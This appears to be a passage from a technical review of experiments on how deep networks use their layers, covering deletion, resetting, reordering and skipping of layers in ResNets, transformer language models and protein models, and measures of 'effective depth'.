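
| Change | If the network is an ensemble | If blocks refine an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one block | Little damage, whichever block it is | Little damage, except early in a stage |
| Delete many blocks | Error rises smoothly | Error rises as the estimate gets rougher |
| Reorder blocks within a stage | Error rises smoothly as trained routes disappear | Little damage, because the blocks work on the same features |
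| Repeat a late block | No clear prediction | Little damage, perhaps an improvement |

Every block lies on exactly half of the routes, so counting routes can't explain why some blocks matter more than others. In two of the four networks that Jastrzębski and colleagues studied, deleting one of the first few blocks was catastrophic, while deleting most later ones had minimal effect. Those two networks had only one convolutional layer outside their residual blocks, and their first block changed the hidden state by up to twice its length. The other two, which included a 110-layer ResNet, had extra convolutional layers between stages that could make some of these large changes, and no single deletion was drastic. The early blocks seem to build new features when no other layer does so, and the later ones seem to refine them.

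Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the last block of the 110-layer ResNet another 20 times. The hidden state grew out of control until they scaled down the block's output. With scaling, accuracy on about 51 borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, a gain of roughly five images. The block can therefore continue its correction when repeated, but only if its output is scaled down.

Other evidence supports the ensemble reading. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) replaced depth with width by placing several residual computations side by side in each block. With the same number of weights, a 14-layer network had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.61% and 6.37% for two versions of the 110-layer ResNet. An 8-layer network did worse, at 7.37%, so some depth was still useful. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) argues that the ensemble is dynamic, with an effective capacity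 that changes during training. The ensemble reading is compatible with the gradual-improvement reading, because a network that sums many small corrections contains many routes and also improves its result gradually. Neither reading requires each layer to build a new level of features.

### Resetting a layer to its starting values

Deleting a layer removes both its learned weights and the computation it performs. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) separated the two by keeping the layer and replacing its weights. They either restored the layer's random weights from before training or drew new ones from the same distribution, and they did not retrain the network afterwards.

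In a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST, replacing any layer's trained weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting a layer to the random weights it had before training was also very harmful for the first layer, but had little effect for the others.

A layer's initial weights and a fresh set of random weights both contain nothing learned from the images, but the other layers trained alongside the initial ones. A layer with random weights still passes on a good deal of information about its input in a scrambled form, which the layers above can learn to use. Fresh weights scramble the input in a different way, which those layers haven't learned to use. The upper layers of the MNIST network were therefore in use, but what they had learned wasn't essential. How far a layer's weights had moved during training didn't predict whether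 it could be reset.

The pattern depended on network size and task difficulty. Upper layers were easier to reset in wider networks and harder to reset on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The sensitive layers were at the bottom of VGG networks but spread throughout ResNets, often at the start of a stage, where the skip connection has to change the shape of the hidden state.

Residual blocks that tolerated a reset also tolerated fresh random weights, probably because the skip connection supplies most of the signal and the random part adds little. The final classification layer, which has no skip connection, tolerated only a reset.

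Zhang and colleagues also trained ResNets with every residual block except the first in each stage frozen at its random starting weights, and ResNets with those blocks removed. The table gives the error in per cent. The column for one reset block gives the average error when each of those blocks is reset on its own in an ordinary trained network.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | One block reset | Blocks never trained | Blocks left out |
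|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.7 | 32.4 | 35.8 | 41.5 |

Training most of the blocks of ResNet-152 raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by four points on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the untrained blocks still help on ImageNet, because removing them lowers accuracy more than leaving them untrained does. That holds for ResNet-152, but ResNet-50 was more accurate without the untrained blocks than with them.

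Layers that could be reset one at a time could not generally be reset together. A five-layer MNIST network failed when Zhang and colleagues reset every layer above the first. Resetting alternate layers worked much better, as did resetting alternate residual blocks in ResNet-152. A layer described as "not essential" is therefore not essential while the neighbouring layers are intact.

### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

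Transformers also have residual connections, so they should tolerate deletions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the single-layer test and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely increased perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Without further training, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Most of the damage came from changes to the first and last layers. Deleting the first layer, or swapping it with the second, was catastrophic in every model and left the predictions spread over many tokens. In the middle layers, a swap did less harm than a deletion. Lad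 and colleagues infer from this that some of the middle layers' operations can be done in either order.

They propose that a language model works in four stages:

1. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention there falls mostly on nearby tokens.
2. Middle layers build features of meaning. Probes for whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences did best here.
3. From about halfway up, layers turn these features into predictions. Units that promote particular tokens become common, most of all at about 85% of the depth.
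4. The last layers suppress unsuitable tokens and sharpen the prediction.

The four stages form a kind of hierarchy in which each level is a group of layers, as in Greff and colleagues' account of ResNets. Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis, and the deletion experiments support only part of it. They show that the network is more sensitive to losing layers at either end than in the middle. The evidence for a boundary between building features and making predictions comes from probes, counts of particular units, and next-token predictions read from the intermediate hidden states.

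Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, changed many middle layers at once, mainly in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24. They compare the layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line, each adding a few strokes or none. If all of them can work on a half-finished picture, the line should survive when some are absent or change places. These are the variants from least to most harmful:

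| Variant | What happens to the middle layers |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All run on the same input; their averaged output goes back in, for three rounds |
| Random order | They run in a shuffled sequence |
| Reverse order | They run from last to first |
| Parallel | All run once on the same input, and the next layer gets the average |
| Skip | None of them runs |
| Repeat | The centre layer runs in place of each of them |

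All but the last of these changes made performance decline gradually as more layers were affected. Running the layers in the wrong order did less harm than skipping them, so they still contributed something useful when their inputs came from different layers than usual. When Sun and colleagues skipped the same proportion of layers in the 13- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama2, performance fell at a similar rate. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in order. The BERT results are less direct evidence because the standard evaluation includes some further training.

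The failure of repetition is poor evidence that the middle layers perform different functions, though Sun and colleagues' conclusion that they do is plausible. Skipping the middle layers loses their different functions just as repetition does, but it was far less harmful, so most of the damage from repetition must come from what the repeated layer adds. If a layer adds a vector v to the residual stream and keeps responding in the same way, ten repetitions will add 10v. Sun and colleagues found that the hidden states did drift away from their normal range, much as they did in the ResNet whose last block ran 20 extra times. Running the layers in random order did less damage than skipping them, and repetition did more damage than either, which is consistent with layers that make different corrections to a shared state.

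They also argue that the middle layers share one way of representing information, because their hidden states point in similar directions. Some similarity is inevitable, since each state is a running total that shares most of its terms with its neighbours. The shuffling results are better evidence, because a model with shuffled layers works only if each layer can use the state it receives.

### Arithmetic depends more on order

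GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, was an exception to the gradual decline. When the middle layers ran in parallel, Llama2-7B held up reasonably well on every other benchmark. Skipping layers and reversing their order also lowered scores on GSM8K and ARC, a set of science exam questions, more than scores on tests of common sense or pronoun reference.

Sun and colleagues give one example in which the model had to find the total price of several items of clothing. With a few middle layers running in parallel, it set up the right multiplications but got the answers wrong, writing 50.50 for 16.50 × 3 and 142 for 42 × 3. They suggest that reasoning requires steps in a fixed order within a single pass through the layers. The strong form of the hierarchy claim would predict this, at least for arithmetic, though one example can't show where the errors usually arise.

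The test format may explain part of the exception. A GSM8K answer is a worked solution of many tokens, and one wrong digit can make it wrong. If a damaged model gets each token right 98% of the time, only 36% of its 50-token solutions will be free of errors. A multiple-choice question requires only one choice, and the model can get some questions right by guessing.

Newer results also show that long answers are fragile, even when they involve no mathematics. In *What Layers When*, Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) made randomly chosen tokens skip each layer of Llama-3.2-1B. When this saved 5% of the computation, average accuracy on GSM8K and a common-sense test with written-out reasoning fell from 31.0% to 10.3%. With 15% saved, the model scored 3.3% on the common-sense questions when it had to write out its reasoning and 20.3% when it only had to choose an answer. On written answers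 about everyday physical tasks, saving 10% reduced accuracy from 22.9% to 7.0%.

But solution length can't explain everything, since ARC scores fell steeply and ARC doesn't require long solutions. Random skipping also affects most tokens, even at a low rate. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, so if a random 5% of tokens skip each one, only 44% pass through them all, and some miss the crucial first layer.

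### Pruning and learning to skip

If a model can do without some of its layers, removing them permanently would reduce the computing resources needed to run it. Gromov and colleagues (2024), Men and colleagues (2024) and others have pruned language models on this basis. According to the review by Sun and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2024) removed whole layers and then retrained the model to recover the lost performance, but the retrained model was still worse at answering factual questions and writing long responses. Sun and colleagues also retrained Llama2-7B on ARC after skipping layers. Retraining improved performance when they had skipped fewer than 30% of the layers, but reduced it when they had skipped more.

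A model can also learn which tokens should skip which layers. Laitenberger and colleagues added a small trainable gate to the output of each attention part and each MLP. Unlike the gates of ReLU units, these gates take values between 0 and 1 and control a whole layer's contribution. They then continued training the whole model with a penalty for open gates. On the written-reasoning tests, Llama-3.2-1B scored 22.1% with 15% of the computation saved, compared with 1.7% for random skipping. They describe this as keeping more than 90% of the baseline accuracy, which is true relative to the gated model at full computation (23.5%), but the score is only about 71% of the original model's 31.0%. The choice of which tokens skip a layer clearly matters, so a layer that is dispensable on average may still be important for particular tokens.

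In *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*, Lawson and Aitchison (2025) trained 12-layer transformers that had, from the start, gates that could send a token past a span of middle layers. The most central layers were skipped most often. They expected easy tokens to skip more layers and save computation. But for the same estimated amount of computation, these models predicted text no better than ordinary transformers with fewer layers. The models were small and trained on only about 10 billion tokens, so larger ones might benefit more. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a trained model's middle layers are wasted computation just because the model still works without them.

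## Skipping layers and erasing token states in Llama and Qwen

A language model that stays accurate without a middle layer may still use that layer when it is present. To find out whether later layers build on earlier ones, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and repeated the tests on other Llama and Qwen models.

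### Skipping one layer

The procedure takes two runs of the same prompt. The first run records the hidden state h_l that enters each layer l. The second run skips layer s and records the new states h̄_l. What layer l contributes is the difference between the state after it and the state before it, so the effect of skipping s on a higher layer l is

effect(s, l) = ‖(h_(l+1) − h_l) − (h̄_(l+1) − h̄_l)‖ / ‖h_(l+1) − h_l‖

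where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Suppose layer 30 normally adds (3, 4), which has length 5, but adds (3, 1) when we skip layer 20. The difference is (0, 3), so the effect is 3/5, or 0.6. The formula compares contributions because the states themselves would differ in any case. Whatever layer 20 would have added is missing from the running total all the way up, even if layer 30 makes no use of it.

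Csordás and colleagues measured how much skipping one layer changed the contribution of each later layer, using ten GSM8K problems, and kept the largest value over all tokens and problems for each pair of layers. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later contributions considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet the second-half layers were about as important as the earlier ones for the model's output probabilities. The second-half layers seem to do necessary work largely independently of one another.

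Two other measurements also place the change around the middle of the network. The contributions become much smaller relative to the residual stream there, and they switch from partly cancelling its contents to strengthening them. Predictions read from the hidden state with the model's own output step (the logit lens) also start to approach the final prediction at this depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the upper half mostly refines next-token probabilities.

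They used maxima because a late layer might matter only rarely. This makes the low values more convincing, since even the most affected token changed little. But ten problems can't rule out uses absent from them, and a high value may come from a single unusual token.

### Effects on later tokens

Skipping a layer can affect the same position through all the layers above it, but it can affect later positions only if attention in a higher layer uses the skipped layer's output. To isolate the effect on later positions, Csordás and colleagues chose a position in the text, skipped layer s there and at all earlier positions, and measured the change only at the positions that followed. Skipping layers in the second half of the network then had hardly any effect, except for a few layers at the very top.

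In an 80-layer model answering the question about Italy, the last position would therefore use little of what layer 60 writes in the "Italy" column. It may still read that column at layer 61 or above, because everything the lower layers wrote is still there.

A layer's effect on later positions must decline somewhat with depth, because layers near the top have few attention layers above them and the last layer has none. That doesn't explain a sharp drop halfway up, where about 40 layers remain. The experiment also uses a fixed text, which excludes an important way for late layers to affect later positions. When a model generates text, its late layers help choose the next token, which is then fed into the first layer. A model that writes out its reasoning can use this route to carry intermediate results forward.

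Unlike in the other models, the lower layers of Qwen 3 32B hardly used one another's results from earlier positions. At about layer 40, a single layer moved most of the accumulated information to later tokens. The late layers had little effect on future predictions, as in the other models.

The pattern does not depend on predicting the next token. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, ran the test on 26 protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids. Many of these models fill in masked positions using the sequence on both sides, so they have no "future" tokens. For these, the researchers masked 15% of the positions, skipped a layer at a random subset of masked and unmasked positions, and measured the effect at the remaining masked ones. In most model families, skipping late layers had little effect, and in many, the difference between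 skipping late and earlier layers grew with model size.

In ESM3, which learns from protein structures as well as sequences, the layers with the least influence on other positions were in the first half of the network rather than at the top. The model's states for a protein's sequence and for the same protein's structure were very similar through about the first 60% of the layers and then diverged. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert the two kinds of input into a common form and that later layers do most of the other processing.

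### Erasing one token's state

Residual erasure measures up to which layer the answer depends on a particular token's state. Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's state at one layer with the average state at that layer over many tokens of GSM8K text, and left the other tokens unchanged. They recorded the largest change in the output probabilities at any token of the answer, and repeated this for every token and layer. If erasing "Italy" at layer 30 ruins the answer but erasing it at layer 50 makes no difference, the model finished using the information in that token's state somewhere between those layers.

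The strong form of the hierarchy claim makes a clear prediction about arithmetic. In (5 + 7) × 3 − 4, the model can't subtract 4 before it has the product. If it carries out the steps in successive layers, it should still need the column for 4 at layers where it no longer needs the columns for 5 and 7. In Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, all the tokens of an arithmetic problem mattered about equally until the middle of the network, and hardly at all after that. The Qwen 3 models used the columns for more layers, but again they didn't use the columns for later steps any longer than those for earlier ones.

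The results were less clear for a two-hop question, where the answer to one question is needed to answer another (for example, "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?"). Even so, erasing a token in the second half of the Llama models had very little effect.

Csordás and colleagues infer that the models don't build later steps on earlier ones. The erasures alone don't establish this, because they show when a column stops affecting the output, not when the model combines its contents with the rest. The last position could collect all the numbers by the middle of the network and then work through the steps in the upper layers. The skipping results count against this explanation because the upper layers depend little on one another, but Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the models solve such problems. The detailed results also come from individual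 prompts. Erasing one token at a time misses information duplicated across tokens, which scrambling all earlier tokens together would remove.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

To look beyond individual prompts, Csordás and colleagues summarised the skipping results in a depth score. If e_l is the average effect of skipping layer l on the higher layers at later tokens, the score is

d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

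This score is the average layer number, weighted by importance. Four layers with importances 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 2, and the reverse order gives 3. If a model used its later layers more for difficult problems, its score would be higher on those problems.

The score did not rise with difficulty level in MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, or with the number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop factual questions. But it was calculated for only 20 problems at each level and 20 questions at each number of hops, using importances derived from maxima, so a small increase could easily go unnoticed. A hard problem may also need a longer written solution without requiring more computation for any single token.

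Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tested Qwen 2.5 models on common-sense sentence completion (HellaSwag), school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (AIME24). They defined the effective depth as the layer where the model switches from computing features to refining its prediction, and located that layer in three ways:

- Contributions: the layers' contributions change from cancelling the residual stream to strengthening it.
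- Divergence: the difference between the logit lens prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum.
- Overlap: the top five tokens of the logit lens share more than 30% with the final top five.

The table shows the effective depth as a percentage of all layers, for the two largest base models.

| Model and measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, contributions | 58 | 65 | 65 |
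| 14B, divergence | 85 | 85 | 90 |
| 14B, overlap | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 32B, contributions | 69 | 73 | 73 |
| 32B, divergence | 95 | 91 | 94 |
| 32B, overlap | 97 | 94 | 95 |

Difficulty has little consistent effect on effective depth, as Hu and colleagues say, but the choice of measure has a large effect. On HellaSwag, the 14B model uses either 58% or 96% of its layers, depending on the definition. For one 1.5B model on GSM8K, the effective depth was layer 1 by the divergence measure and layers 16 and 23 by the other two. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, so we cannot yet compare effective depths between studies.

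Both studies combine results from many tokens of an answer. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using short family stories whose answer is a single token. For example, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model has to say what Elizabeth is to Michael. The stories linked 2 to 10 relationships, with 100 stories of each length.

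In most of the smaller models, the accuracy of predictions read from the hidden states began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains. Curth and colleagues also changed one relationship in a story and used patching to follow the information about it. In longer stories, this information generally began to spread to other positions at an earlier layer, so the model used more layers to combine information across tokens. They describe the evidence for pretrained models as limited, and the patching used at most 30 stories per setting. Still, this evidence is reason enough not to conclude that depth use is fixed, since the previous tests may have been too coarse.

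Other findings also suggest that some predictions take fewer layers than others. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that the first token of a factual answer such as "New York City" appeared among the leading predictions at a later layer than the tokens after it. Function words also appeared earlier than nouns and verbs, but this is weaker evidence because a word like "the" can be right early merely because it is the default guess. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens.

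Gupta and colleagues also patched states from a sentiment task into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when the states came from low layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they came from higher layers. This suggests that the kind of answer is determined partway through the layers and the specific option is selected in the upper ones. That is broadly compatible with the idea that the upper layers refine a prediction, though selecting the right option can be the hardest part of a question.

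### Does a deeper model compute anything new?

If a deep model uses its additional layers for new computations, some of its hidden states should be hard to predict from those of a shallower model. Csordás and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller one's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model roughly corresponds to layer 24 of the large one. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps.

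Some of this correspondence is unavoidable, because both models start from tokens and end by predicting the next one. Matches between intermediate layers are more informative. However, the best available match may still be poor, and whatever the map fails to predict could include computations that the small model lacks. Csordás and colleagues compared only one pair of models because training the maps took a lot of compute.

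Hu and colleagues found that larger Qwen 2.5 models have more effective layers, but that these make up about the same share of all layers. By the contributions measure, the share on HellaSwag was between 58% and 69% for base models from 1.5B to 32B. On GSM8K, however, it varied widely, from 43% to 73%.

These models differ in width as well as depth. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models that differed only in their number of layers. They then replaced one layer at a time with its best linear approximation, and counted a layer as effective if this raised the model's error by more than 10%.

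| Layers | Effective layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 13 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 15 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 18 | 13.47 |

Adding 20 layers increased the number of effective layers by only six and improved perplexity slightly. The count for the shallowest model is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper reports that 75% of that model's layers are effective. A layer that a linear map can replace may still be useful, since a linear operation can put information into a form that the next layer requires.

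Muhtar and colleagues attribute the decline to the growth of the residual stream. As this running total grows, each new contribution changes it less. They found slower growth and better use of depth in models that use only part of their weights for each token. This may be why the contrast between early and late layers didn't grow with size in ProGen3, a protein model of this type. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) likewise concludes from hidden states that most layers in language models don't build higher-level features from lower-level ones.

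Still, across 132 language models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models scored higher on benchmarks, even after accounting for width. The small refinements made by additional layers can evidently improve performance.

### Training models that use more of their depth

Csordás and colleagues also found evidence that transformers can spread successive steps over successive layers. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, some to predict the whole text and others only the answers. They used both an ordinary transformer and MoEUT, which applies the same layers repeatedly. An ordinary transformer that learns an operation at layer 5 must learn it again at layer 15 to use it there, whereas MoEUT can reuse the operation because its layers are shared.

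Residual erasure showed that all of these models used more depth for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, especially when it didn't have to predict the questions. Questions are largely unpredictable, so learning to predict them may take up capacity the model could use for calculation. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT scored 63% when it learned only the answers and 36% when it also learned the questions. The ordinary transformer scored 48% and 41%. The finding about depth rests on visual inspection of four examples, one of which all the models got wrong. If it holds up, the basic transformer design doesn't prevent step-by-step computation, and the fixed depth of the large models comes from how they were trained.

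Further training had less effect. After Csordás and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on the same arithmetic, its computation appeared much deeper by their summary measure. But erasures on individual problems showed that only the last one or two tokens before the answer had changed. The measure uses a maximum, so one strongly affected token made it look as if the whole calculation had moved.

Curth and colleagues got clearer results when they trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories. These models, particularly the larger ones, reached the right answer at higher layers for longer chains. But they lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. Models given only a small adjustment to their attention weights kept both abilities, but they reached their answers at similar depths for all chain lengths.

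Training a model to write long chains of reasoning doesn't seem to make it use more of its depth either. Hu and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 models with versions trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and found no consistent difference in how they used their depth. The trained models apparently benefit from writing more tokens, while the depth of computation for each token stays about the same.

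In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) grew models by starting with a shallow network and repeatedly inserting copies of its middle layers during training. They used an existing method, MIDAS, and their own variant, LIDAS, which chooses the layers to copy slightly differently. On a test that requires tracking the values of variables, an ordinary 24-layer model nearly reached its final accuracy by layer 18. The grown models' accuracy kept rising until the last layer, and their depth scores were higher.

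The grown models with 1.7 billion weights predicted text about as well as the ordinary one but reasoned better. On mathematical word problems, the ordinary model scored 13.8%, MIDAS 16.1% and LIDAS 18.6%. On simple synthetic reasoning tasks, they scored 34.8%, 40.9% and 47.3%. Greater use of depth may help with some kinds of reasoning, but it is not the only way to improve and does not reliably predict improvement. A fourth model, which scaled down the input to its later layers, had a lower depth score than the ordinary model but still got 44.4% on the synthetic tasks, more than MIDAS. On the word problems it scored only 11.0%.

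### Similar states do not mean idle layers

Researchers sometimes infer that layers are redundant because the hidden states before and after them look alike. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, show that this inference is unsafe. They use "effective depth" for yet another quantity, which is equivalent to one divided by the average similarity between all pairs of layers:

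D = L² / Σ_i Σ_j sim(i, j)

L is the number of layers, and each layer has a similarity of 1 with itself. D is 1 if all the states are alike and L if no two are alike.

Now suppose that every layer adds something entirely new, so that the contributions are equal in size and uncorrelated. The state after layer i is the sum of i contributions. The state after a later layer j contains all of those and j − i more. With the similarity measure that Gahtan and colleagues use, the similarity of the two states is then i/j. For a given j, the similarities with all lower layers add up to

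(1 + 2 + … + (j − 1)) / j = (j − 1) / 2

Summing over all j gives L(L − 1)/4. Each pair occurs twice in the formula for D, and the layers' similarities with themselves add L, so the total is L(L + 1)/2. Therefore

D = 2L / (L + 1)

For a network with 32 layers, this is 64/33, or about 1.94, and it stays below 2 however deep the network is. The states after layers 31 and 32 have a similarity of 0.97, even though layer 32 adds something unrelated to everything before it. Someone who took 1.94 as the number of useful layers would dismiss 30 layers, although all 32 contributed equally.

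Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and its measured value of 1.47 is 24% below this reference. Of the 16 models that Gahtan and colleagues tested, 15 had values below their references, largely because the contributions of real layers are correlated. This correlation indicates some repetition, but correlated contributions can still be useful. Networks with random weights had values fairly close to those of trained networks, so the measure mostly reflects the residual connections rather than what a model has learned.

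Skipping and erasure don't rely on similarity between states, so this criticism doesn't apply to them directly. But a skip can still have less effect on higher layers because more contributions have accumulated there. If all contributions are equal in size and uncorrelated, removing one changes the state by 32% of its length after ten layers and by only 11% after 80. Any single omission would then affect a high layer less, even if that layer used everything below it. This could explain part of the weak dependence among Llama's upper layers, but it would produce a gradual decline, whereas Csordás and colleagues found a sharp drop in the middle of the network. It also doesn't explain why the same late layers matter a lot for the current token but little for the ones that follow.

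## Freezing, scrambling or hiding the prompt from upper layers

Csordás and colleagues erased one token's state at a time. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz instead changed the states of all the earlier tokens at once, so only the current token, whose column produces the next word, kept its own state.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which have 32 layers each. Besides the questions about capitals, the models answered 1,000 questions from SQuAD by copying the right words from a paragraph, and summarised 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. All three models did very badly at arithmetic, so for sums of single digits the researchers switched to Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics. Llemma solved only about 80% of the problems with two numbers and 50% of those with three.

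### Processing the prompt and reading it

Freezing the earlier tokens at layer k tests only whether they need further processing, because the current token can still read their old states. Noise, from random vectors or shuffling, is a harsher test because it scrambles those states at layer k before the upper layers process them. The earlier tokens can't recover the lost information, since each attends only to itself and the tokens before it, which are all scrambled. If the answers stay correct, the current token had already collected what it needed by layer k. A model can therefore answer correctly under freezing but fail under noise if its upper layers still read the prompt but need only its layer-k states.

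With the capitals, freezing the earlier tokens did no harm from about layer 15 upward, roughly the top half of the network. Replacing them with noise did no harm only in roughly the top 30%, starting at about layer 20 to 25 depending on the model. In the layers between, the models still had to read the earlier tokens but no longer had to process them.

Accuracy usually rose abruptly at some critical layer, from close to chance to much higher. That layer ranged from 8, for freezing in Llama2-7B, to 25, for shuffling in Yi-6B.

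### Swapping Italy for France

Noise shows when the prompt stops mattering, but not whether the model was using the country's name in particular. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz therefore replaced the states of "Italy" with those of "France" from another prompt, choosing pairs of countries whose names have the same number of tokens. Each model had a clear transition point, below which the swap changed the answer to "Paris" and above which the model still answered "Rome". In the top third of the layers, the swap no longer affected the answer.

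The noise test also wipes the column of the question mark after "Italy", and the models tolerated this from about the transition point upward. Above that point, the last position therefore isn't getting the country indirectly from the question mark. By around two thirds of the way up the network, the last position evidently holds the information needed to answer "Rome".

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz propose that these models work in two phases. The lower layers gather information from earlier tokens, and the upper layers mainly process it within the current token's column. The answer didn't depend on any features that the upper layers would have built in the earlier columns, which counts against the strong form of the hierarchy claim for those columns. But the model may still build features step by step in the current token's column, because freezing and noise left all of its layers running.

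### Where the two phases blur

The other tasks fit the account less well. The table gives the layer from which each change was harmless.

| Task | Model | Freezing | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | All three | About 15 | About 20 to 25 |
| SQuAD | Llama2-7B | About 20 | 25 to 27 |
| SQuAD | Yi-6B | 25 | Never fully |
| SQuAD | Mistral-7B | 30 | Never fully |
| Summaries | Llama2-7B | About 20 | Never |
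| Summaries | Mistral-7B | Never fully | Never |
| Arithmetic | Llemma-7B | 16 | About 29 |

On SQuAD, Mistral needed almost its full depth to process the paragraph, although freezing from the middle of the network had worked on capitals. Llama2 sometimes did slightly better with frozen states than without. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz applied noise to Yi and Mistral, accuracy rose sharply somewhere between layers 15 and 23 but never reached its normal level. The jump supports two phases, as they argue, but the remaining shortfall means that some reading of the paragraph continues near the top.

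Summaries were the most sensitive to noise. Naming a capital takes one look-up, whereas writing a summary requires the model to keep going back to different parts of the article. The noise also covers the summary written so far, since those words are earlier tokens too, so the damage could come from losing the article, the unfinished summary or both. The table omits Yi because the paper gives conflicting accounts of it.

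In arithmetic, accuracy rose steadily as the noise moved up, and reached its normal level only when the noise was in the top 10% of layers. The curves for problems with two and three numbers looked similar, even though the three-number problems were far harder for the model.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also skipped attention in every layer from k upward. On the text tasks, this did about as much damage as shuffling. On arithmetic, it reduced accuracy to chance regardless of k. They suggest that every digit matters in a sum, so the model has to use attention in all its layers. But if Llemma still needed information from the digits in its last few layers, noise there should have been just as damaging, and it was harmless. Skipping attention also stops the current token from attending to itself, which noise doesn't. Llemma may depend on this self-attention rather than on further information from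 the digits.

### Hiding the task but not the sentence

A prompt often contains both instructions and material to work on, and a model may stop using the two at different depths. *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (Sia, Mueller and Duh, 2024) studied the two separately in translation between English and French. Each prompt contained an instruction, five pairs of translated sentences and a new sentence to translate. The labels around the sentences were neutral, so only the instruction and the examples showed that the task was translation.

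One experiment used attention knockout to hide the instruction and examples from a chosen layer and all layers above it, while keeping the sentence to be translated visible. The output was scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and each test was repeated with five random sets of examples.

When the context was hidden from a low layer upward, the models scored close to zero. In the Llama 3.1 models, the score rose from almost nothing to almost normal as the starting layer moved up through a few middle layers. Above these layers, access to the context made little or no difference. Sia and colleagues call the point where this begins the task recognition point. The table shows where the scores levelled off. The figures for Llama 7B come from an earlier version of the paper.

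| Model | Layers in model | Scores level off at layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | About 25 |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | 15 to 20 |
| Llama 7B | 32 | 18 into French, 14 into English |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 16 into French, 13 into English |

The instruction-tuned Llama models levelled off at the same layers as the originals. In GPT-Neo and BLOOM, the number of examples made little difference either. Sia and colleagues can't explain why GPT-Neo levels off so much later than BLOOM, a model of similar size.

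GPT-Neo and BLOOM could lose the examples at an earlier layer and still translate normally if the instruction stayed visible at every layer. These models score almost nothing when they get an instruction and no examples, so the instruction apparently helps them only once they have partly processed some examples. The instruction-trained Llama model did better than the original when it lost the examples in the lowest layers, as one would expect.

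Hiding the new sentence as well had a much larger effect. In the earlier version of the paper, GPT-Neo and Llama 7B never got close to their normal scores, whichever layer the masking started from. Llama 3.1's scores recovered slowly as the masking started higher up, often only when it started a few layers below the top. A model can therefore identify the task by the middle of the network and still need access to the source text in much higher layers. Translation resembles summarising in this respect, because each new word depends on a different part of the source.

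The recognition point may look lower than it is because the words already translated stay visible in this set-up. Once the output contains some French, the model hardly needs the examples to identify which language to continue in. The measured layer may therefore mostly reflect how the model gets the first few words right.

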